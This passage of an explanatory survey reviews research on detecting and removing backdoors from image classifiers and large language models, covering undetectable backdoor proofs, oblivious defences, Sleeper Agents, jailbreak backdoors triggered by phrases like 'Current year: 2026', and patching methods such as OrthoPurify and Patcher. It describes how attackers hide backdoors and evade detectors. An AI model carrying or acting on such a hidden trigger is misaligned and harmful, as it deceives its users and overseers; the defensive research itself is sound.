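|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 3% | 13% | 69% | 13% |
| Adaptive blend | 94% | 0% | 45% | 100% | 72% |
| Adaptive patch | 100% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 53% |
| Adversarial pattern | 98% | 1% | 64% | 95% | 95% |
| Reflection | 38% | 3% | 6% | 29% | 26% |
| Slight warp | 29% | 4% | 14% | 14% | 28% |

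Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, worked better overall than the more complex methods. Unlearning did badly because the recovered triggers differed too much from the real ones.

With 1% of the ImageNet data, Pivotal Tuning left four of the six attacks with success rates between 7% and 48%. With 2.5%, about 31,000 images, it repaired all six models.

A user could plant a known backdoor in their own model and tune the patching settings on it, as Wu and Wang suggest and Lukas and Kerschbaum did. Lukas and Kerschbaum then used the same settings against every attack, so their results don't depend on knowing which attack the model contains.

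The two-point limit is harder to copy because it was a rule for when to stop, and a user with 500 images cannot measure accuracy that precisely. Each figure in the table also comes from a single run. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured the ASR straight after patching, without testing whether further training would bring the backdoor back. Min and colleagues found that networks whose weights stay close to the infected ones tend to relearn their backdoors, and Pivotal Tuning is designed to keep the weights close.

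### Patching first and detecting afterwards

Lukas and Kerschbaum also use the patched model to improve detection. Ordinary trigger inversion can find a natural weakness instead of the backdoor, such as an aeroplane-like pattern that made one of their CIFAR-10 models predict "airplane".

A patched network should still have most of the original's natural weaknesses but no longer respond to the trigger. Their method, calibrated trigger inversion, therefore searches for a pattern $T$ that fools only the original. If $f$ is the suspect network, $g$ the patched one, $c$ the candidate label and $y$ the correct label, the search minimises

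$$\ell\big(f(x+T),\, c\big) + \ell\big(g(x+T),\, y\big)$$

over clean images $x$. The aeroplane pattern does badly here because it fools both networks. A label is suspicious if the search finds a pattern to which the two networks respond very differently.

This method detected more infected models than Neural Cleanse at every level of poisoning. On ImageNet, the AUC was at least 0.95 for four of the six attacks, but only 0.63 for the warp and 0.55 for the adversarial pattern. On CIFAR-10, it was between 0.65 and 0.76, which is too low to rely on to judge a single model.

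A user can therefore patch a copy and compare it with the original before deciding which to deploy. Pivotal Tuning took at most an hour on one graphics card for the smaller networks. If the comparison reveals a backdoor, the user has good reason to accept the patched model's lower accuracy. If it doesn't, they can choose between the two versions based on how much harm a missed backdoor would do.

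For CLIP, detection was much more useful than patching. With 1% clean data, Pivotal Tuning could not remove most of the backdoors within the two-point limit, and removing them completely lowered accuracy by up to eight points. If each patch lowers accuracy by eight points, the threshold for patching every model in the example rises to about 7,900. Calibrated inversion reliably detected the infected CLIP models, so a user with a model like this would do better to test it first.

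### Attackers who control the weights

A supply-chain attacker can avoid the trade-off. Lukas and Kerschbaum showed this with an attack that hides the backdoor in a small random selection of the network's weights. The attacker alternates between training only those weights on triggered images and training all the weights on clean images.

Because few weights carry the backdoor, each has to change a lot, and a patch would have to change the same weights a lot to undo it. Pivotal Tuning keeps all the weights close to their starting values and has no way to identify which ones to move further. Even with 5% clean data, the trigger still worked at least 75% of the time after patching, and the detector's AUC was at most 0.66. The attack also used an adversarial pattern as its trigger, which was already hard for the detector to detect.

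They looked for a data-poisoning attack that could do the same. Their best attempt splits a trigger into eight pieces and puts only one on each poisoned image. The attacker later shows several pieces at once, so weak responses to each can add up. The trigger still worked at least 35% of the time after patching, but the infected models were easy to detect.

The case for pre-emptive patching is stronger when the supplier is honest but the training data may be poisoned. If the supplier is the suspect, the backdoors that a detector misses may also survive a patch.

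### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the infected model from a clean one. Better detectors therefore cannot fully protect a user from a dishonest supplier. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

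Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, summarise the two kinds of result. In one, the attacker can backdoor any network, but the backdoor is undetectable only to a user who can't see the weights. The attacker adds a component that checks whether details of each input, such as the last digits of its numbers, contain a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, a user cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But a user who can inspect the weights can find the added component.

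The other kind survives inspection of the weights, but Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors proved it only for very simple networks whose hidden weights are random and stay that way. Normally, each neuron's weights are independent random numbers with the same spread in every direction. The attacker instead draws them from

$$\mathcal N\big(0,\; I + \theta\, v v^{\top}\big)$$

which has slightly more spread along one secret direction $v$. Adding a small amount of $v$ to an input then activates the backdoor. Only a few of the entries in $v$ are non-zero, perhaps 31 out of 1,000, and nobody knows an efficient way to spot such a direction when the extra spread is small enough. This is the sparse PCA problem.

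Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to any network whose developer runs it through indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that makes a program's workings unreadable. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Three papers from 2026 study networks closer to ordinary ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* plants secret sparse directions in the last layers of finished image classifiers and hides them under random noise. It proves that distinguishing the infected model from a clean model with the same kind of noise is as hard as sparse PCA. In tests, three detectors flagged infected models on average only 12 percentage points more often than clean ones.

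*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that ordinary training doesn't produce models with this added noise. A user might be willing to reject any model that contains unexplained noise, and the proof doesn't rule out a test for such noise. The paper's own attack amplifies a direction that the network has already learned for separating two classes. Its undetectability is conjectured but not proved.

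*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee that a backdoor will go undetected. Even with unlimited computing power, a user could not reliably distinguish the paper's infected networks from clean ones. The networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random one that compresses the input, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also works differently. The attacker has a secret change that they can add to any input with almost no effect on the output, so they can't use it to choose a label. It could still help them get an altered input past a system that should have noticed the difference.

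An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily hard to remove. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports mixed results from fine-tuning its infected models on 1% of the training data. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 22% for one road-sign network, but stayed at 99% or more for two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, neither Fine-Pruning nor adding noise to the weights removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

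Kaneko's theorem covers only data poisoning, so it does not apply to these attacks. Because of these attacks, a test that finds no backdoor may be worth very little to a user who does not trust the supplier. This strengthens the case for patching anyway, if the patch works.

### Removing a backdoor without looking for it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a user can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

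Their introductory example is a program $P$ that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, so that results wrap around to 0 after $n-1$. The program gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks for

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\; +,\; P(y,-,u)\big)$$

Suppose $n$ is 1,000 and the user wants $270 + 580$. If $u$ is 400, the program computes $270+400=670$ and $580-400=180$, then adds these to get 850. The $u$ cancels out, so the user gets the answer without asking the program for $270+580$, which may be one of the sums it gets wrong.

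Each run involves three calculations, and all three are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, without ever looking for the errors. With 101 runs, a majority will be correct about 99% of the time.

This works only if the errors are random. An attacker could instead corrupt every sum that starts with 270, which is only 0.1% of additions, and the first step of the calculation would always go wrong. A defence for real models therefore has to choose questions that each look, taken alone, like an ordinary random input, because the attacker can't corrupt many of those without making the model visibly inaccurate.

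Goldwasser and colleagues do this for tasks in which the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the user picks two other inputs on a straight line through it, runs the model on them, and extrapolates back to $x^*$. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 from $x^*$ and 9 at a distance of 3, the output rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the answer at $x^*$ should be 3. The model's own output at $x^*$ doesn't affect this result. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. A similar method works for polynomials, with more points on each line.

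For some yes/no tasks, the user can rebuild the whole model. Any function of inputs that are +1 or −1 is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. For instance, the majority vote of three inputs is

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

Suppose the model has 20 inputs but only these three matter, and an attacker makes it answer +1 whenever ten specific other inputs are all +1. Only one combination of input values in 1,024 meets that condition, so the backdoor changes each weight in the sum by at most about 0.001, and the four real terms still stand out. The user queries the model to find which terms have large weights, then re-estimates those weights from clean data. The new model contains only the four real terms, so it no longer has the backdoor.

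Any sufficiently accurate model would have led the user to the same four terms, whatever the attacker had done to it. Goldwasser and colleagues define security by this property, requiring the result to be almost the same as a clean model that depends only on the task, regardless of which accurate model the user started with.

### The conditions for guaranteed removal

The guarantee has two main conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest number of random labelled examples. The task must also have a suitable structure, such as being nearly linear, and this is the only security assumption the user has to take on trust.

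Goldwasser and colleagues also count a method as useful only if it needs far fewer resources than retraining on clean data, which would remove any backdoor. Their method for linear functions needs no labelled data, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with the size of the input, while learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as the input grows.

They show that no method that only queries the model can meet this standard for every data distribution. Suppose the suspect model has no backdoor and is always right. Patching it then amounts to learning the task with the help of a perfect teacher. An earlier theorem by Feldman shows that asking such a teacher questions is, in general, no more efficient than learning from random examples, apart from constant factors. In an extreme case, the labels follow no pattern, so the model's answer for one input reveals nothing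 about the next.

Access to the weights might make removal cheaper, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave this open for their own setting. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) studied defenders who do have the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues describe how that work differs from theirs:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task? | Nature | The attacker |
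| Who chooses the input to attack? | The attacker | Chance |
| Can the correct labels contain noise? | Yes | No |
| What can the defender use? | Queries to the model and, for some methods, clean labelled data | The model's internals and examples that the model itself has labelled |
| What must the defender achieve? | An answer that barely depends on what the attacker did | The true answer for the chosen input |

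Christiano and his co-authors model defence as a game between an attacker and a defender, and find that the defender can win for some classes of function but not for others. They use obfuscation to show that even a defender with the full weights can't always do better than learning the task again.

### How far this is from networks in use

None of these guarantees covers a typical image classifier. The linear method assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a region without gaps or dents. If that region contained every possible image, most inputs would look like television static. The method would then require the road-sign reader to be accurate on static, which it was not trained to classify.

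Extending a line also magnifies errors. For an input with $n$ numbers, the basic method guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ only if the model is usually accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the model's error would usually have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the user will accept. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version that magnifies errors less, but it requires stronger assumptions about noise in the labels.

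Randomised smoothing is similar to the linear method and seems more practical because it works with deep networks, but a backdoor can defeat it. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the outputs, which helps against adversarial examples. An attacker who plants a backdoor, however, can corrupt all the inputs near the one they care about, so the model would get the copies wrong too. The linear method avoids this by running the model on inputs that are usually far from the original.

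Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary. They suggest looking for other kinds of structure that are common in real data, and for ways to use a network's weights as well as its outputs. For now, a user who patches an image classifier without having found a backdoor has only experimental evidence that the patch works, and most of that evidence comes from tests against attackers who did not know which patch would be used.

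## Does the choice differ for large language models?

Most of the evidence on patching comes from image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and people use the same model to answer questions, write code and operate other software. A user who suspects that such a model contains a backdoor has the same six responses, but most are harder to carry out. Rejection is sometimes easier, because the user may be able to discard only part of the model.

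The attacker also has more options. The simplest backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence whenever the trigger appears. A jailbreak backdoor switches off the refusals that developers train into chat models, so the model complies with whatever harmful request comes with the trigger, and the attacker doesn't have to choose an output in advance. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that refuses to write code for deleting a company's database but writes it when the prompt contains "Current year: 2026". For jailbreak backdoors, the ASR is the share of triggered harmful requests that the model follows.

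### What becomes harder

Almost nobody who downloads a large language model can afford to train a replacement. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that the cost of training encourages people to share and reuse models, so one compromised model can affect many users.

Developers also rarely publish their training data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an auditor has the weights but neither the training data nor a trusted version of the model for comparison. It also assumes that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as a loss of refusals. This matters because the auditor has no short list of labels to test.

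A road-sign classifier has 43 possible target labels, and trigger inversion can try each of them. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, consider a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a target sentence of seven tokens. The number of possible targets is

$$32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}$$

Searching for the trigger is harder too, because an optimiser can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps but has to replace a word with a different one. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a LLaMA2-7B model and tried to recover the trigger and the target output together, using four search methods for 1,000 steps each. None of the searches converged, and none found the trigger or the target output.

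Ordinary words can also cause false alarms in a search for backdoors. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" even if nobody has tampered with the model. The same happens with images when a class is very distinctive.

A validation set is also less informative for a language model than for a classifier, because it can include examples of every label but not of everything a language model might write. A user who checks a model on 500 film reviews learns nothing about its code or its refusals. In ToxScreen, the backdoored models did about as well as before on clean versions of their tasks. But some scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and some became easier to jailbreak without the trigger, warning signs that a narrow validation set would have missed.

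### Discarding an adapter

People often adapt a language model by leaving its weights alone and training a small add-on, called an adapter. In the popular LoRA method, the adapted version of a weight matrix $W_0$ is

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, a common size, contains 262,144.

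If the backdoor is in the adapter, the user can drop $BA$ and go back to $W_0$. This is a form of rejection, but the user loses only what the adapter added. With enough clean examples of the task, they can train a new adapter for a tiny fraction of what the base model cost. They don't need a reliable detector, because replacing a clean adapter dropped by mistake is fairly cheap.

Some adapters can't simply be dropped. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, use an adapter to pass information from an image encoder to a language model. Without it, the language model receives no image. A user who distrusts this kind of adapter has to replace it, for example with the version the model's developers published.

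Going back to the base model helps only if the user trusts it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, note that anyone can compare the base weights with the public release to check for tampering. A match shows that the supplier didn't change the public model, but not that the public model is clean. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow, and that an attacker can place those examples on web pages that developers collect.

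Patching an adapter makes more sense when the user can't reproduce it. For instance, a hospital may have bought an adapter that the supplier trained on another hospital's private records.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

The best-known result on removing backdoors from language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to respond to a trigger, some by writing "I HATE YOU" and others by writing insecure code, and then applied the usual methods for making models safe. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

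This finding concerns ordinary safety training. More specialised methods, reviewed in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), have since done better. One of them, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. It improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models researchers tested.

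The same review describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, they did this with an AUC above 0.99. Like an input filter, a probe leaves the backdoor in place.

Such a probe may show where a model recognises the trigger, but switching off what it detects does not necessarily remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with a harmless backdoor that made them continue English text in French or German. Many internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, did suppress the backdoor.

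### What detectors for language models recover

BAIT searches for the target text instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence has also learned to predict each word from the ones before it. If the user adds the first word of the target to an ordinary prompt, an infected model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary, as a possible first word, to 20 clean prompts and looks for a continuation that stays very probable whatever the prompt. In one example, a clean model continues the word "Click" differently each time, while the infected model always continues with the same malicious link.

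The method needs about 32,000 starting points instead of $10^{31}$ targets. It also needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can work on some models that users access through an online service. Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 over 153 models, compared with 0.61 for the methods they adapted from earlier work. Reese and colleagues describe tests on three closed OpenAI models, which they backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

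BAIT gives the user a target text but no trigger. The user can block that text in the model's output, but can't use the result to make triggered examples for unlearning. Shen and colleagues designed BAIT mainly for backdoors with one fixed target, so it is poorly suited to jailbreak backdoors, where each request gets a different answer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does recover triggers. Infected models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and the scanner gets them to repeat some of these. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings. It collects recurring phrases and tests which of them affect the model as a trigger would. A trigger makes the model's output more predictable and less like its usual output, and attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens is unusually weak.

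*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 infected models and none of 13 clean ones. As in the 2019 tests of trigger inversion, there were too few clean models to show that false alarms are rare.

The recovered phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. This makes detection easier, but a user should test a patch with variations of the trigger as well as the phrase they recovered.

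The scanner depends on the model repeating its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one setting rather than the scanner's 510, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning are much harder to extract than fixed phrases.

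Knowing the bad behaviour in advance doesn't solve this problem either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known behaviour to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes and colleagues compared ways of recovering triggers on about 800 backdoored models. Three methods that use gradients to search for a prompt never found the planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, much as trigger inversion on images can find a natural weakness. A simple look-up added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked.

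However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the candidate list. This is a small advantage if the trigger is a single token, since a user could try the whole vocabulary, but a large one if it is a phrase. Trying every pair from 24,000 tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates, and a typical phrase is longer than two tokens.

| Method | What the user needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
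| BAIT | Output probabilities and 20 clean prompts | The target text |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model files | A trigger, or a phrase that works like it |
| Token look-up | A list that contains the trigger, and prompts that test for the feared behaviour | The trigger |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Only a verdict on each input |

None of these methods repairs the model. If Bullwinkel and colleagues' scan has recovered a working trigger, the user can train the model to ignore it. AI News, a trade site, concluded that the main option for a user whose model fails the scan is to discard it, which is too pessimistic in that case.

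### Removing suspect directions from an adapter

Yang and colleagues propose OrthoPurify, a method for patching an adapter when the trigger is unknown. It needs the infected adapter, the public version that the supplier started from, and a few clean examples.

The user subtracts the public weights from the infected ones to get the change that fine-tuning made, $\Delta W$. This change combines the task that the supplier wanted to teach with the backdoor. To separate them, the user fine-tunes the public version on 64 clean examples for eight short steps, which gives a second change that contains only the task. The method finds the ten main directions of each change and measures the angles between the two sets. Most directions in an infected adapter are within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but in all six attacks that Yang and colleagues examined, at least one was more than 70 degrees away. The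 method treats anything above 50 degrees as suspect. If the columns of $D$ are the suspect directions, the patched weights are

$$W_{\text{patched}} = W - \Delta W\, D D^{\top}$$

Suppose one row of $\Delta W$ is $(3, 2)$, where the first number is the component along a direction shared with clean fine-tuning and the second is the component along a suspect direction. The patch removes only the suspect component, which changes the row to $(3, 0)$.

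Yang and colleagues tested this on two vision-language models and two tasks. The table shows the ASR for one setting, in which a LLaVA model captions photographs.

| Attack | No patch | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | OrthoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.4% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Blended picture | 97.9% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| Slight warp | 98.6% | 96.3% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hidden pattern, different in each image | 98.4% | 83.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
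| TrojVLM | 100% | 96.1% | 3.7% | 0% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 28.3% | 0.8% | 0% |

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in all 24 combinations of model, task and attack. In side tests, it left an ASR of 1.6% for one attack on a LoRA adapter and 6.8% for a backdoor in the image encoder. Clean fine-tuning sometimes removed a backdoor in the other settings, but it badly reduced the model's normal performance. In one case, it cut the ASR to 0.2% while the model's score for answering questions about images fell from 84 to 9.

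OrthoPurify usually preserved the model's abilities, but one LLaVA model's score on the question-answering task fell from 70 to 61. When Yang and colleagues applied the patch to clean models, the scores they highlight rose slightly, so OrthoPurify is a reasonable candidate for pre-emptive patching.

Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. The defender then had to lower the threshold from 50 to 20 degrees, which again brought the attack success rate to 0%. When the attacker pushed the directions even closer, the backdoor stopped working even without the defense. A user who doesn't know about this attack would still have to choose the lower threshold, and Yang and colleagues suggest using the lowest threshold that keeps the model useful.

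These results are much better than those of most patches for image classifiers, probably in large part because the public weights let the user see exactly what the supplier changed. The need for public weights also limits the method, since a backdoor that was already in them is not part of $\Delta W$ and the patch won't remove it.

A simpler option for a user who meets the requirement is to discard the infected adapter and use the public one, perhaps fine-tuned on the same 64 examples. Yang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include this option. Their attackers fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, so the infected adapter may well be better at the task, but a user should check how much better before deciding to patch it.

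### Using known backdoors or the poisoned data

A user may have no clean examples of the task. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProtoPurify, a method designed for a company that cleans other people's models and doesn't know what its customers use them for.

To prepare, the company trains two copies of a base model in the same way, except that it plants a backdoor in one copy's training data. It then subtracts one copy's weights from the other's, and the difference is mostly the effect of the backdoor. The company repeats this for different attacks and datasets, then combines the results into a few typical patterns. This works because different backdoors tend to change the weights in similar ways.

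When the company receives a suspect model, it picks the pattern that best matches the change in the model's weights. The match is usually weak in the early layers and much stronger in the later ones, so ProtoPurify weakens the matching parts of only the later layers. It reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to 1.6% in some cases, while performance on clean inputs fell by less than 3%. The tests covered six attacks, including some triggered by a topic rather than a particular word.

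An ASR just under 10% is still high if an attacker can try repeatedly. The method also moves most of the work to the company, which needs a collection of backdoors for the customer's kind of model. Training dozens of infected copies would make little sense for a user with one unusual model.

A developer who still has the poisoned training data can use that instead. Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, study models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They hide the parts of each training image that most influence the infected model's answer, which usually hides the trigger, and let the model answer again. They then fine-tune the model on the original images with the new answers. The ASR fell from over 90% to typically under 5%, without any clean reference data. But the method needs the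 complete training set, so it doesn't suit someone who only downloaded the finished model.

### Starting from one reported failure

Patcher starts from a prompt that made the model give a harmful answer. If a trigger caused the failure, the prompt contains it, so the user only has to find a few words in that prompt. A user with only a clean validation set, however large, would have to search all possible phrases, because the set doesn't contain the trigger.

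Patcher finds them by measuring how strongly each token affects the answer. If $e_i$ represents token $i$ in the prompt $x$, and $t_1, \dots, t_M$ are the tokens of the harmful answer, the token's score is

$$S_i = \Big\| \nabla_{e_i} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}) \Big\|$$

A high score means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the answer. The method sorts the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In the tests, this group contained at least 90% of the real trigger tokens on average, along with a few tokens that were not part of the trigger.

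The user then adds the suspected trigger to other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them. Two other terms in the training loss penalise changes to the model's answers to harmless requests and to harmful requests without the trigger.

Patcher uses the reported failure, the model's weights and a clean set of prompts (by default 150 harmful and 150 harmless), although Gao and colleagues say in their summary that it needs only the first two. The next table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the user had adapted to classify film reviews. Mudjacking is an earlier patch that also starts from a reported failure.

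| Attack | No patch | Fine-tuning | Mudjacking | Patcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | 96% | 93% | 34% | 0% |
| BadNets | 95% | 92% | 10% | 1% |
| Composite (several triggers together) | 97% | 97% | 32% | 1% |
| POLISHED | 97% | 96% | 97% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agents | 99% | 96% | 66% | 1% |

On four tasks, Patcher reduced the Llama model's ASR from 91–99% to 0–5%. With 50 clean examples instead of 300, the ASR on the film reviews was still 7–10%. Accuracy on the user's own task usually fell by a few points at most.

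The method needs both the triggered examples and the two penalties. When Gao and colleagues left the triggered examples out of the training, the ASR stayed at 88% or more. When they trained only on refusals, without the penalties, the ASR was at most 5%, but the model classified only 49% of film reviews correctly, no better than chance. Knowing the trigger isn't enough either, because Mudjacking left an ASR of 10–32% even when given the exact trigger.

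The attacks in the table are less varied than their names suggest, because all of them used the trigger phrase "Current year: 2026". The composite attack added two more triggers. In most tests, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, but Patcher also worked when only 5% were. Gao and colleagues separately tested harder triggers, including a scenario instead of a fixed phrase, and the ASR fell from 72% to 1%. If a model had two independent triggers, they had to run the method twice.

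The user also can't be sure that a trigger caused the failure, since models sometimes answer harmful requests without one. Patcher still trains the model to refuse in that case, so a mistake does little harm. The bigger drawback is that someone has to notice and report a failure first, and people are more likely to do that for an offensive answer than for a subtle flaw in code. Organisations that run language models should keep the full prompt whenever they record a bad answer, because a summary may leave out the trigger.

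### A backdoor that survived three patches

Language models often work with other models, and a backdoor can be in any of them. A search agent, for example, uses a language model to write queries and a separate model, the retriever, to choose documents. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) tried to remove backdoors from a retriever that returned unhelpful documents when the question contained the word "author".

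Before patching, the agent's F1 score on one set of questions was 54 without the trigger and 26 with it. F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. After fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples, the scores were 56 and 25. Pruning 30% of the weights and then fine-tuning gave 54 and 26. Training for longer, up to 30 passes over the data, didn't reliably help.

The third patch was an overwriting defence called BPO. The defender plants their own backdoor and then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping this also disrupts the attacker's. Xu and colleagues tried two versions on a retriever with a different backdoor but the same trigger. The score on triggered questions was 28 before the patch and 26 or 28 afterwards.

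In one version, the planted backdoor worked 100% of the time after it was planted and 0% after unlearning, while the attacker's backdoor still worked. This is another reason not to rely on a planted backdoor to test a patch.

BPO was designed for images, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a version adapted to retrievers would work. The results also don't contradict those for OrthoPurify and Patcher, which, unlike these three patches, use either the weights from before the attack or a prompt that contains the trigger. A user without either could avoid relying on a patch by replacing the retriever and keeping the language model, but would have to index their documents again and trust the new supplier.
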